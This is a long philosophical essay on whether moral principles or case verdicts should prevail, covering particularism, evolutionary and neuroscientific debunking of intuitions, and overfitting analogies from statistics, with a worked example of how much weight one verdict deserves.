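Brad Hooker's objection to particularism is also partly practical, because people often have to rely on what others will do. If a farmer helps her neighbour with his harvest in September because he has promised to help with hers in October, she needs to know that he won't decide then that his promise carries no weight. She might find it easier to trust a neighbour who thinks promises always count. Dancy replies that a particularist can be just as firmly committed to doing what a case requires. That is true, but the farmer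 may not know her neighbour well enough to predict how he will see the case. She also has to worry about special pleading, since he can always find some difference between his promise and the ones he thinks other people should keep.

Particularists also object on practical grounds that people who rely on principles may stop noticing anything their principles leave out. Väyrynen answers that principles can direct attention without replacing it, and that a rule can be a good guide even if it isn't strictly accurate. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" might work well in ordinary life, even if what makes killing wrong is some more specific feature that a few killings lack. But a rule that is useful because it is simple shouldn't automatically overrule a verdict about an unusual case, since its usefulness comes from ordinary cases and unusual cases are where it may be inaccurate.

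### What a Moorean response would need

Particularism doesn't imply that people's verdicts are reliable. Even if Dancy is right about how reasons work, a town full of prejudiced people could look at the case in front of them and wrongly approve of a lynching. A particularist could even deny that there is any moral knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a philosopher who thinks morality is a useful fiction, but one without principles.

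Particularism can make some mistakes harder to find. A judge who gives harsher sentences to one ethnic group can cite some difference between any two cases to justify the disparity. A generalist can ask him which principle makes that difference relevant and then test the principle on other defendants. A particularist can also ask for a reason, but can't insist that it apply in other cases.

A Moorean doesn't have to be a particularist, as Ross's response to Moore shows. Some Moorean premises are awkward for particularists. "It is wrong to torture children for fun" is an absolute principle, so a particularist who denies that there are any true principles can't hold it fixed as it stands. Dancy can, because he allows for a few true principles, but he can't attribute his confidence in it to particularism.

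Particularists can reject premise 1 of the sheriff argument simply because it is an absolute principle, but this is not a purely Moorean response, because it relies on a theory about which premise is false and why. The theory is also much less certain than the verdict. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the hanging would be wrong, and only 50 per cent sure that Dancy is right, shouldn't base the first belief on the second.

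To support a Moorean response, a particularist needs evidence that the person judging the case can tell which features count and what might disable them. It would help to show that she judges similar cases well and that prejudice or self-interest isn't affecting her judgment of this one. A follower of Ross needs to show that the principle he holds fixed remains credible after reflection on hard cases such as the miser. If he relies on an overall verdict instead, he has to treat it as a probable opinion, though that can be enough if the opposing premises are less probable. A defender of hedged principles has to show that the case isn't an exception before using it to refute anything.

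Anti-theorists have more to prove, because their best arguments are about what theory is good for. Even if Williams is right that people would live worse lives if they had to justify all their feelings, the verdicts they reach without justification might still be mistaken. To defend those verdicts against an argument, an anti-theorist would have to show that people who rely on judgment make fewer mistakes than people who correct their judgments with principles.

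## Arguments for trusting principles over verdicts

The sheriff case began as H. J. McCloskey's objection to utilitarianism. Writing when lynchings were still a possibility in the American South, he imagined a sheriff who could frame an innocent man to stop a white mob from lynching half a dozen others. He thought the objection decisive because utilitarianism might require the sheriff to frame the man. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, grants that the argument is effective as long as nobody challenges the verdict that this would be wrong, but as a utilitarian he does challenge it.

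### Where verdicts come from

Singer thinks evolution, religion and custom produced many of our verdicts. Like Olson, he thinks natural selection explains why people feel special duties to their children and to those who help them. Monkeys groom one another and may attack a partner that doesn't return the favour. Singer thinks human ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment could have developed from such exchanges. People who have given up Christianity may still have reactions to suicide and euthanasia that they learned from Christian parents and teachers.

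He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They suggested the siblings might be hurt, although the story made clear they weren't. Many ended by saying they just knew it was wrong. Their reasons evidently weren't the basis of their verdict. But a Moorean also keeps a verdict she can't explain, so the study alone doesn't show that they were mistaken. It gives more reason to doubt the verdict when combined with a good explanation of why people would condemn incest whether or not it was wrong.

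Singer had already attacked reflective equilibrium in "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" (1974), and he repeats the attack here. Rawls compared moral theories to scientific ones, with considered judgments as the data. Singer objects that a scientific theory has to explain its data, while a moral theory has to establish what people ought to do, so the best moral theory could conflict with all our ordinary verdicts. He does not object to a version of reflective equilibrium that allows for this, as Norman Daniels's "wide" version might, but he thinks such a version is close to vacuous.

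This shows that a moral theory doesn't have to *explain* verdicts, but the verdicts might still be evidence. A jury isn't trying to explain why witnesses say what they say, yet it would be foolish to ignore their testimony. Singer therefore needs his claims about where verdicts come from, which are reasons to think that verdicts are unreliable evidence.

Singer also needs something to put in their place, and he suggests an axiom from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Evolution is unlikely to have favoured this belief, since caring about strangers merely because they are human gave nobody an advantage. Singer calls it a *rational intuition*, though he admits it isn't easy to say what gives a moral judgment a rational basis.

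### Does touching the victim matter?

Singer's main example comes from experiments by Joshua Greene and his colleagues. The driver of a runaway trolley will hit five workmen unless he steers onto a side track, where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this is wrong.

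Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify both verdicts. One suggestion was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But most people still approve of steering the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five and only the body of a man lying on it would stop the trolley. Steering uses him as a means too. Greene instead asked what causes the verdicts, and suggested that the thought of killing someone with one's bare hands provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of throwing a switch doesn't. Brain scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people judged "personal" cases like the footbridge. Singer adds that our ancestors could only kill at close quarters, so they evolved no comparable reaction to switches. He says it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or one that became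 possible only two hundred years ago.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. It isn't enough to say that emotion produces the footbridge verdict, because emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. Nor is it enough to say that the verdict is a quick shortcut, since nobody can show that a shortcut gives wrong answers without knowing the right ones. The best version of the argument, he thinks, is this:

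1. The verdict against pushing responds to whether the harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the verdict responds to something morally irrelevant, and people shouldn't trust it.

The second premise is a moral judgment, so no brain scan could establish it. Anyone who accepts both premises can draw the conclusion without knowing which part of the brain is involved.

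Berker also doubts the first premise. Greene's team counted a harm as personal if the agent creates a new threat that causes serious bodily harm to a particular person. Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample. Five people are sitting on a giant lazy Susan in the path of a trolley. Someone can push it to swing them clear, but it will then crush a bystander. Pushing it counts as personal under the definition, yet Kamm judges it permissible. Greene now accepts that his definition was wrong. If nobody knows exactly which factors produce the footbridge verdict, it is too early to call them irrelevant.

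Singer also relied on a finding about response times that did not hold up. People who approved of pushing had seemed to take longer to answer, as if reasoning had overcome their first reaction. But the personal cases included some that nearly everyone rejected at once, such as hiring a man to commit rape, and these lowered the average time for disapproving answers. Greene's team found no reliable difference when they left these cases out.

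Berker is right about the scans, but experiments can still help debunk a verdict. People often don't know which features of a case affect their verdicts, and a psychologist can find out by changing one feature at a time. The debunker then needs a principle on which the feature that affects the verdict doesn't matter, and that principle has to be more credible than the verdict. So this kind of debunking still requires the comparison that a Moorean asks for.

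Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, continues to argue that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, summarises one of his arguments as the claim that people facing unfamiliar problems should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotional reactions. This has some force. A driver who learned to brake on dry roads has reason to distrust her reflexes on ice, even before she knows how to brake there. But reasoning also needs premises, and we might have learned premise 1 from easy cases too. The sheriff's problem is also not obviously unfamiliar, since people dealt with angry crowds and convenient victims long before trolleys existed.

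### The pond and the envelope

The debunker has a better example in a pair of cases about helping, because the suspect feature is easier to identify. Singer imagined someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save her, but would ruin his shoes, worth about $200. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk past. Peter Unger compared this with receiving an envelope from a group of aid organisations that could be expected to save even more lives with $200. Most people think it is fine to send nothing.

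Singer suspects that physical distance produces the difference, and Unger that it is how *conspicuous* the suffering is. If Unger is right, three attractive claims conflict:

- It is seriously wrong to leave the child in the pond.
- It is not seriously wrong to ignore the envelope.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to whether people must help.

Singer and Unger reject the second claim. They keep a verdict as well as a principle, so their position doesn't simply favor principles over verdicts. Their solution is also very demanding. Someone who has already given away most of her income would still have to save the next drowning child, so by the same reasoning she would have to donate when the next envelope arrives.

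Kamm defends the verdicts on both cases by arguing that physical distance can matter in itself. She examines many variants of a case to find the principle that fits her verdicts, then looks for an idea that would make sense of that principle. Her idea here is that people may give their own interests extra weight because each person acts from their own point of view. That point of view has a location, and so do their means of helping, so it might make sense for them to have stronger duties to those nearby.

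Nye (2015), in *Directly Plausible Principles*, finds Kamm's explanation of why distance matters hopelessly obscure. He imagines a slaveholder who says that persons have a colour, that their rights are located in their persons, and that people identify with those of their own colour. This argument sounds much like Kamm's and justifies nothing. The parody works against her explanation, but it isn't a reason to give up her method of comparing cases, because without her lazy Susan case it would be much harder to see what was wrong with Greene's definition.

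A defender of the two verdicts could also say that many other people could answer the envelope, and perhaps nobody has to do more because others won't do their share. Nye tests this with another case, taken from Singer and Unger. Two children are drowning, and one of two bystanders walks away, though he could easily save a child. The other has ruined his shoes saving the first child and can save the second by ruining a $200 jacket. It is unfair that he has to bear both losses, but this is a terrible reason to let the child drown.

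### Principles that are plausible directly

Nye thinks that moral argument should ultimately rest on principles that are *directly plausible*, meaning that they seem true when people consider them apart from what they imply. On this view, a verdict can suggest a principle or help people understand it, but they shouldn't reject a principle merely because it conflicts with their verdicts.

He imagines an aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons but is scrupulously polite to other aristocrats. The aristocrat believes it is less wrong to beat someone who isn't a gentleman. When he asks what being a gentleman amounts to, he finds only parentage, education and manners. It now seems much more plausible to him that none of these affects how wrong it is to cause a man pain. But the old principle fits his verdicts better. If he tried to fit his principles to his verdicts, he might go on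 beating peasants. Considering more cases might not help, because the same prejudice would affect his verdicts on those too.

Nye gives strong arguments against treating verdicts as fixed data, but he is less convincing when he says that they should never count against a principle. He allows the two drowning children to count against the principle about fair shares, because the case shows what that principle means and makes it seem implausible. McCloskey could say the same about the sheriff, since Premise 1 sounds much less attractive once people see that it makes a prisoner's innocence irrelevant in itself. It is hard to tell whether a case clarifies a principle or merely conflicts with it, and people may draw the line wherever it suits their theory.

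Directly plausible principles also need not favour utilitarianism. Nye says that both Sidgwick and Ross used this method, and Ross found it self-evident that promises matter morally. Nye relies only on a modest principle, that it is wrong not to prevent serious harm when doing so takes a relatively trivial sacrifice. He thinks a stronger principle, requiring people to help until their sacrifice is roughly as great as the harm they prevent, has little initial plausibility. He says that supporting it would take a detailed argument like the one Shelly Kagan gave in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) against the idea that people may favour their own interests.

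### Huemer's formal principles

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) agrees with Ross that moral knowledge starts from intuitions, which he understands as claims seeming true before any reasoning. But he thinks people should distrust intuitions that are likely to be biased, such as those that favour the person who has them, those specific to that person's culture, and those that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. An intuition's level of generality matters because it affects which mistakes are likely.

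| Kind of intuition | Example | Main weakness, according to Huemer |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | The trolley should go onto the side track | Emotion, culture and evolution |
| Mid-level | Other things equal, people should keep promises | The same biases, and overgeneralization |
| Abstract | The right act has the best consequences | Overgeneralization |
| Formal | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Few, if any |

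*Overgeneralization* means accepting a general claim after thinking only of typical cases. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins, Lefty and Righty, fire at the same man, and Lefty's bullet kills him a moment before Righty's would have. Lefty caused the man's death, but the man would have died anyway. Most people give up the general claim as soon as they hear this. Premise 1 is an abstract principle, so it may also be an overgeneralization.

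Huemer gives most weight to formal principles, which don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad. One is *transitivity*, the principle in the table. Another is that there can be no moral difference without a non-moral one, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith take as their starting point. Few people have strong feelings about transitivity, and no culture teaches it to children as a rule of conduct.

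Formal principles can still put pressure on verdicts. Suppose it is wrong to harm one person in a certain way for the sake of a slightly greater benefit to someone else. Huemer then imagines two acts with these effects:

| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Suppose two acts, A and B, affect the same two people. Each act seems wrong, because it harms one person to benefit the other. But doing both benefits both people, so it seems permissible. This conflicts with the formal principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

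As it stands, that principle has a simple counterexample. If either of two drugs would poison a patient by itself but together they would cure her, a doctor shouldn't give her only one, but may give both. Huemer also offers a more careful version, on which the second act must be wrong *given that* the person does the first. This avoids the counterexample, but a defender of Ann and Ben's rights can reply that the second act stops being wrong once the first is going ahead. Huemer mentions a reply of this kind but doesn't settle whether it succeeds, so he has shown only how formal principles *might* overturn a firm moral belief.

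Huemer also has an answer to Sharon Street, who argues that if evolution contaminated our moral beliefs, the beliefs we use to correct others are contaminated too. Suppose that six witnesses separately report a getaway car's number plate. Four give different numbers and two agree. The detective should believe the two, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the odds against two of the six choosing the same wrong number at random are about 145 million to one. Huemer thinks that accurate moral intuitions would likewise agree with each other, while inaccurate ones would scatter. But he also says that each bias pushes intuitions in a particular direction. If so, inaccurate intuitions that share a bias could agree too.

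### An attractive principle that was false

A general claim can be false even when it is formal and unemotional. The logician Gottlob Frege relied on assumptions that imply what philosophers now call the *comprehension principle*, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, such as the set of all prime numbers. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the condition of not being a member of oneself. A set of all the sets that meet this condition would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. No such set can exist, so the principle is false.

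Huemer uses the example to show that a claim can still seem true to people who know it is false. The example also creates a problem for his test of which principles deserve special trust. He says that people drop an overgeneralization when they hear a good counterexample, as they do after hearing about Lefty and Righty. But they call an apparent counterexample to transitivity a *paradox*, which he takes as a sign that they understand why transitivity must be true.

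Stuart Rachels gave such a case. It starts with a year of ecstasy, then two years of slightly weaker pleasure, then four years of pleasure slightly weaker still. After twenty doublings, a stage lasts more than a million years. Each stage seems better than the one before, but a vast stretch of barely noticeable pleasure doesn't seem better than the year of ecstasy. People find this paradoxical, but they also call Russell's discovery a paradox, and it showed that the comprehension principle was false. So calling something a paradox may show only that people are reluctant to give up a principle.

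Russell refuted Frege's principle by deriving a contradiction from it, which is stronger evidence against a principle than any moral verdict. A utilitarian could fairly say that nobody has derived a contradiction from premise 1. The example still gives us reason not to trust a principle just because no emotion or custom could explain its appeal, since people can also be wrong because they haven't thought of the right case.

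### Does debunking stop at verdicts?

Singer and Huemer both need selective debunking, which discredits some moral beliefs and spares others. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that debunking arguments of this kind assume there are moral truths independent of what people think, since otherwise there would be no such truths for evolved beliefs to get wrong. He also argues that using them selectively is incompatible with a more sweeping argument, which he attributes to Richard Joyce and Street. Natural selection favoured whatever values helped people to have descendants, whether or not those values were true. If that is a reason to doubt some moral beliefs, it is a reason to doubt moral beliefs in general.

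Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried in 2012 to show that Sidgwick's axiom is an exception. In *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), Kahane replies with a dilemma. If evolution discredits the belief that people may favour themselves and their families, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, since an animal that didn't mind being burned would leave few descendants. Without that belief, people who follow the axiom must count everyone's good equally but have little idea what to count. If the belief about suffering can be defended, Kahane thinks the argument against favouring one's family fails.

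Singer might reply that each person knows from her own experience that her pain is bad, while nobody has comparable experience of owing more to a cousin than to a stranger. This would be a real difference, but the argument would then depend mostly on introspection and very little on evolution. Nye adds that a belief doesn't become more trustworthy because it was a by-product of evolution and gave nobody an advantage. The simplest explanation of how such a belief arose doesn't involve moral truth either. Nye thinks an evolutionary explanation should worry people only when they aren't sure that a defensible principle supports the belief. The belief that pain gives people a reason to avoid it is so plausible that its origin doesn't matter. But many people find it nearly as plausible that parents owe special care to their children, so Nye's defence may protect some of the beliefs that Singer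 hoped to discredit.

The sweeping argument also threatens formal principles. Barnett explains in *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology* that the same problem arises for beliefs about anything without causes or effects, which on some views includes numbers. If transitivity is a fact of that kind, it can't have caused anyone to believe in it. Barnett thinks the challenge fails, and a Moorean can agree for the reason Fuqua gave, that it may also discredit mathematics. But if it fails, evolutionary history in general isn't enough to discredit verdicts, and debunkers have to rely on narrower explanations, such as an aristocrat's interest in thinking well of aristocrats.

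### Which principles escape

No moral principle clearly escapes the sweeping argument. The formal principle that cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way is the best placed to withstand narrower explanations. Transitivity is almost as well placed, though Rachels's case is a serious challenge to it. Neither principle gives any verdict by itself, but each can show that a set of verdicts is inconsistent. Together with other attractive claims, formal principles can also lead to conclusions that most people reject, such as the repugnant conclusion in population ethics.

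Some people also accept principles about what is morally irrelevant when they have nothing to gain from believing them. An aristocrat may accept that parentage doesn't affect how wrong it is to beat a man, and a rich person may accept that the conspicuousness of someone's need doesn't affect whether she must help. Self-interest can't explain why they find these principles plausible. Someone could still dispute such a principle on its merits, as Kamm disputes the principle that distance is irrelevant.

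Sidgwick's axiom that everyone's good counts equally only partly escapes evolutionary debunking. Evolution doesn't easily explain why anyone would believe it, but applying the axiom requires a view about what is good, and evolution can explain the most obvious such view.

Premise 1 goes further than any of these. A person can accept that everyone's good counts equally and that several deaths are worse than one, and still deny that the sheriff may hang the prisoner. To get from the axiom to premise 1, she would have to add that only consequences matter, which might be an overgeneralization from the many ordinary cases in which doing the most good wrongs nobody. A utilitarian can try to debunk the verdict instead, perhaps by tracing ideas of guilt and desert to the punishment of cheats. But he would also have to show that innocence is irrelevant in itself, and that is much harder to believe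 than the irrelevance of shoes, distance or parentage.

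## Models that put a number on the weight of verdicts

Premise 1 may overgeneralize from easy cases. People can also err in the other direction, by rewriting a principle every time a verdict conflicts with it. Statisticians call the corresponding mistake *overfitting*, making a theory match its data so closely that it reproduces the data's errors. Some philosophers think their colleagues overfit theories to verdicts. The comparison also gives a rough way to estimate how much a single verdict should count.

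### What overfitting is

Suppose y always equals x, and a student who doesn't know this takes four measurements. Three are right, but at x = 2 she misreads the value as 5. She then tries to predict y at x = 4.

| x | True y | Measured y | Best straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | none | 5.5 | −14 |

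A cubic equation has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all four points. It then predicts −14 where the true value is 4. The straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses every point, but its prediction of 5.5 is much closer. The bad measurement is also the point farthest from the line, which gives the student a reason to check it that she wouldn't get from the cubic, since the cubic fits every point.

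Scientists call the adjustable numbers in a model its *degrees of freedom*. Williamson (2023) explains in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that an equation with as many degrees of freedom as there are data points can always fit them perfectly. When new data arrive, the old curve almost certainly misses them, and a curve that fits all the data may look completely different. Scientists therefore accept a looser fit in exchange for a simpler model.

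### Verdicts as faulty data

Williamson's piece is a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), which argues that philosophers often ignore this lesson. He asks readers to imagine scientists who permanently reject a theory as soon as anyone reports an observation against it. Even if they found a true theory, they would eventually reject it because of a faulty observation. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call such a method *error-fragile*. Williamson thinks philosophers come uncomfortably close to it when they treat one verdict about an imaginary case as a refutation.

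The danger grows with the number of cases. Suppose a theory of knowledge has to fit 60 verdicts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 60 are right is about 5 per cent, so a theory that fits every one of them almost certainly fits at least one wrong verdict.

Taking more care might not help. Philosophers have discussed many of the standard cases for decades, and Williamson thinks other people mostly share their verdicts. But people can agree because they all use the same *heuristic*, a quick rule of thumb that usually works. A shared heuristic can mislead everyone in the same way, just as a flaw in an experiment's design produces the same wrong result in every laboratory. One of Williamson's examples is the *persistence heuristic*, the assumption that small changes don't matter. It lets someone go on believing that a friend is in London after the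 friend has taken a step, but it also makes every claim in Frances's series about one more cent look true, though they can't all be.

Williamson's main example of overfitting is the search for a definition of knowledge. After Gettier, philosophers added a condition when they found a definition too weak and an alternative when they found it too strong. Each repair led to new counterexamples. He compares the result to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits whenever an observation didn't fit. Some definitions became so complicated that ordinary speakers could hardly follow them, though they were supposed to describe a concept those speakers used every day.

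Kelly took the reaction to Gettier as a model of how to treat verdicts. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, thinks philosophers may have reacted wrongly. He judges a theory by four tests:

1. It should conflict with few intuitions. Weak intuitions count for less than strong ones, and a conflict does less damage if someone can explain the mistake.
2. It should have few unacceptable theoretical consequences.
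3. It should pick out something theoretically important, and define it in terms that are important too.
4. It should be simple.

People once thought that whales were fish, and Weatherson thinks they could have corrected this without learning anything new about whales, just by learning that living in water wasn't the most important thing most fish had in common. In the same way, he suggests, people could learn from a good theory that Smith does know that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first test, but may do better than its rivals on the other three. He thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that this makes it the best theory.

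Weatherson also notices that moral philosophers already treat counterexamples differently, rarely regarding one as immediately fatal to utilitarianism. He thinks they are right, because moral intuitions have often been wrong. For thousands of years, for example, many people found slavery acceptable. On his view, McCloskey was too quick to call the sheriff case decisive. But the verdict still counts, and by the first test it counts for a lot, since it is strong and the case isn't especially strange.

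The other tests are hard to apply. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, asks whether "justified true belief" is a more natural category than "true belief produced by a reliable process". He sees no obvious answer and no obvious way to find one. The problem gets worse when one theory is slightly simpler and the other fits slightly more verdicts.

Williamson is a leading critic of counterexamples, but he accepts the Gettier verdicts and rejects the theory Weatherson defends, that knowledge is justified true belief. He objects, for example, that animals and small children know things, although it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. He also says that anyone who blames the Gettier verdicts on a heuristic would have to identify the heuristic, find independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces those verdicts, and explain why "know" means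 justified true belief anyway. He knows of no promising attempt. A utilitarian who blames a heuristic for the verdict on the sheriff faces at least the first three of these tasks.

### When a complication is worth having

A theory can gain a degree of freedom without overfitting. In the 1940s and 1950s, logicians had no satisfactory way to interpret sentences containing "possibly" and "necessarily". Knowing that a sentence is false doesn't settle whether it is possibly true. Saul Kripke solved the problem by evaluating sentences at many "possible worlds", which added a degree of freedom to the theory. Linguists, economists and computer scientists later used his method for problems he hadn't set out to solve. Williamson regards Kripke's addition as clear progress.

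This suggests a test for ethics, which is whether a clause added to a principle to handle one case also explains others. Someone might respond to the sheriff case by adding to premise 1 that nobody may knowingly punish the innocent. This addition also explains what is wrong with collective punishment, planting evidence on a suspect and jailing a fugitive's family, which people condemn seemingly for the same reason. It therefore looks like more than a repair made to save one verdict. The test doesn't settle the dispute, though, because a utilitarian can reply that these practices also do harm in the long run.

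In a review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Greco (2025) calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter". A bullet biter accepts the strange consequences of a simple theory instead of complicating it. For example, Williamson believes that a single hair separates being bald from not being bald. In a companion essay, *Biting Bullets*, Greco explains why someone would accept such consequences.

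His example is a standard model in philosophy and economics that represents a person's beliefs as a set of possibilities. Someone who knows only that a die has been rolled starts with six possibilities, each with probability 1/6. If she learns that it landed on a prime number, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with probability 1/3. The model also implies which bets she should now accept.

Real people sometimes forget which numbers are prime. To allow for this, a modeller could use twelve possibilities, so that each number appears once as prime and once as not prime. But the model implies nothing about what a person will believe or bet when she hears that the number is prime, so the modeller has to put in each answer by hand. Greco prefers a model that is wrong about some people but explains something about the rest. He thinks we generally have to bite bullets to have theories that explain.

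He contrasts bullet biters with particularists, who can keep every verdict but can't explain any of them by a general principle. This is a fair complaint about Dancy's kind of particularist, but not about Chisholm's kind, who looks for principles and can prefer simple ones. Explanatory power is also only some evidence that a theory is true. Premise 1 would explain many verdicts if it were true, but the sheriff needs to know whether it is right about his prisoner.

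Williamson denies that modern AI refutes the argument, though AI models with enormous numbers of adjustable parameters often predict well. He replies that developers train these models on vast and mostly accurate data, and judge them by their predictions, not by how much they help anyone understand. A model trained on people's verdicts might learn to predict their verdicts on new cases, but its predictions would not show which verdicts were true.

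### Curve-fitting in ethics

The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to ethics two decades before Williamson's book. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), he complains that many writers on medical ethics rely on intuitions specific to health and medicine. He treats verdicts as data points and moral principles as the curve through them. Large errors produce bumps in the data that are hard to tell apart from real bumps in the curve. So the more error people expect in their verdicts, the simpler the principles they should prefer, which Weinberg sums up as "more noise means simpler curves".

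The errors may be worse in some areas than in others. If people have reason to distrust their verdicts about medicine, they can rely more on principles that fit their verdicts about everything else. Hanson says this might, but need not, favour a principle as simple as utilitarianism. That caution is right, because expecting more errors is no reason to choose a simple principle that doesn't account for most of their verdicts, such as "Always keep your promises".

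Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later proposed a well-known version of value extrapolation, read Hanson's paper before publication. In an email, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that its opening ideas sounded like what a maturing AI would come up with "to learn and quantify human ethics".

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead extends the argument and concludes that people should trust their moral intuitions less. They should be especially suspicious of intuitions that fit the pattern of a known bias, even if they feel sure the bias isn't responsible. They should also distrust intuitions that belong to a set of firm convictions that can't all be true. He thinks people should judge a moral view by the classes of cases it gets right or wrong, and not reject it because of a few counterexamples. By this standard, the verdict on the sheriff matters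 more if it represents a whole class. It probably does, since premise 1 also has trouble with promises and with the stranger on the footbridge.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers uses Kant as an example of overfitting in ethics. Kant held that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, never merely as a means. The principle doesn't mention sex, yet he also defended the "superiority of the husband to the wife". Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but someone could get this result by starting with Kant's principle, noticing that the people around him thought unequal marriage was fine, and adding a clause to fit their verdict. The clause would justify unequal pay and unequal political rights as well. It would also hide the conflict that might have led Kant to question the verdict.

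Powers grants that the best objection to Kant's view of marriage is simply that it is wrong, but the example shows how an awkward conflict can be useful. It doesn't show that the simpler principle is always better; "Whatever the king commands is right" is simpler than nearly any decent morality. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are otherwise equally good.

Scientists can detect overfitting, for example by setting aside some data and checking whether the model predicts them. A philosopher could do the same with verdicts, but would learn only whether a principle predicts people's verdicts. If those verdicts are mistaken, a principle that reproduces the mistakes could still pass the test. As Powers says, a weather forecaster can look at the sky, but nobody can check in the same way whether it is right to turn the trolley.

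Powers suggests being more selective about cases instead. On this proposal, people should be more willing to revise a principle because of a case if a simple rule, such as "harm one person to save many", generates that case. The ordinary trolley and footbridge cases pass this test. Powers is more doubtful about a case of Kamm's in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five and will stop only if the trolley hits someone else. The sheriff case passes easily, so anyone who wants to exclude it as an outlier needs a different reason.

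### How much should one verdict count?

Hanson's rule says which way to adjust, but not how far. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there is a correct rating, from 0 to 100, of how wrong each act is, and that both verdicts and principles are imperfect attempts to measure it. (Whether values are something that verdicts can measure is a further question.)

Maya judges that breaking a certain promise would rate 60. Her verdicts have a typical error of 4 points, by which a statistician would mean their standard deviation. The square of this is the *error variance*, so the variance of her verdict is v = 16. A principle predicts 40, with an error variance of p. If the two errors are independent and neither measurement leans in a known direction, her most accurate estimate is a weighted average, in which the weights are

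weight on the verdict = p / (p + v)

weight on the principle = v / (p + v)

Suppose the principle is that all broken promises are equally wrong. It has one adjustable number, which Maya estimates by averaging her verdicts on 16 other broken promises. Averaging 16 independent errors divides the variance by 16, so p = 1 and the principle's typical error is 1. Her verdict on this case gets a weight of 1/17, or about 0.06, and her best estimate is about 41. She should almost ignore that verdict, because the principle combines her verdicts on 16 other cases.

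This assumes that the principle is true. If promises differ in ways that matter, the principle may be badly wrong about some of them no matter how many verdicts she averages. Suppose this adds a systematic error of typically 8 points. Its variance of 64 brings p to 65, and the weight on the verdict rises to 65/81, or about 0.80. Her best estimate is now about 56.

Her verdicts may also share a bias. Perhaps her strict upbringing shifts them all by the same unknown amount, typically 8 points. The principle inherits this bias because she built it from her verdicts. The formula would now give the verdict a weight of 65/145, or about 0.45, but this is wrong because the two errors are no longer independent. The bias affects both measurements equally, so it can't explain why they disagree. Only the other errors can, so the correct weight is still 0.06, though her estimate is now much less accurate.

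| What might be wrong | Weight on the verdict | Typical error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent errors | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| The principle leaves something out | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| All her verdicts share a bias | 0.06 | 8.1 |
| Only this verdict has the bias | 0.01 | 1.0 |

In the third row, averaging 1,600 verdicts instead of 16 would hardly help Maya, because the typical error of her estimate would still be about 8. She needs a source of information that doesn't share the bias, such as the verdicts of people with a different upbringing, or a principle she finds plausible for some other reason.

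McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, uses the difference between noise and bias to attack Williamson's whole comparison. Simple models help scientists because they do not fit random noise. McIntyre argues that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, it is usually because of systematic bias, which simplicity does not reduce. *The Material Theory of Induction* likewise warns against drawing general lessons about simplicity from a technique for handling random noise.

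This is a serious objection, and Williamson's own examples make it harder to answer. A heuristic that everyone shares produces the same error every time, so it is more like Maya's upbringing than random misreadings. A simple theory can still expose a bias, but only if the bias affects some verdicts and not others. If the aristocrat's pride distorts his verdicts about peasants but not those about gentlemen, a principle that fits his verdicts about gentlemen will reveal the others as outliers. Beckstead's advice to look for verdicts that match a known bias is useful here, because it targets the biased verdicts directly.

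The example also shows when a Moorean response makes sense. If Maya's verdict had a typical error of half a point, v would be 0.25, and it would get a weight of 0.80 even against the principle with an error of 1. A Moorean premise is a claim with a very small error. One can also defend a less certain verdict by arguing that the principle leaves something out. If premise 1 is an overgeneralization from everyday cases, it may have a large systematic error in the sheriff's case, however many everyday cases it fits.

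### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

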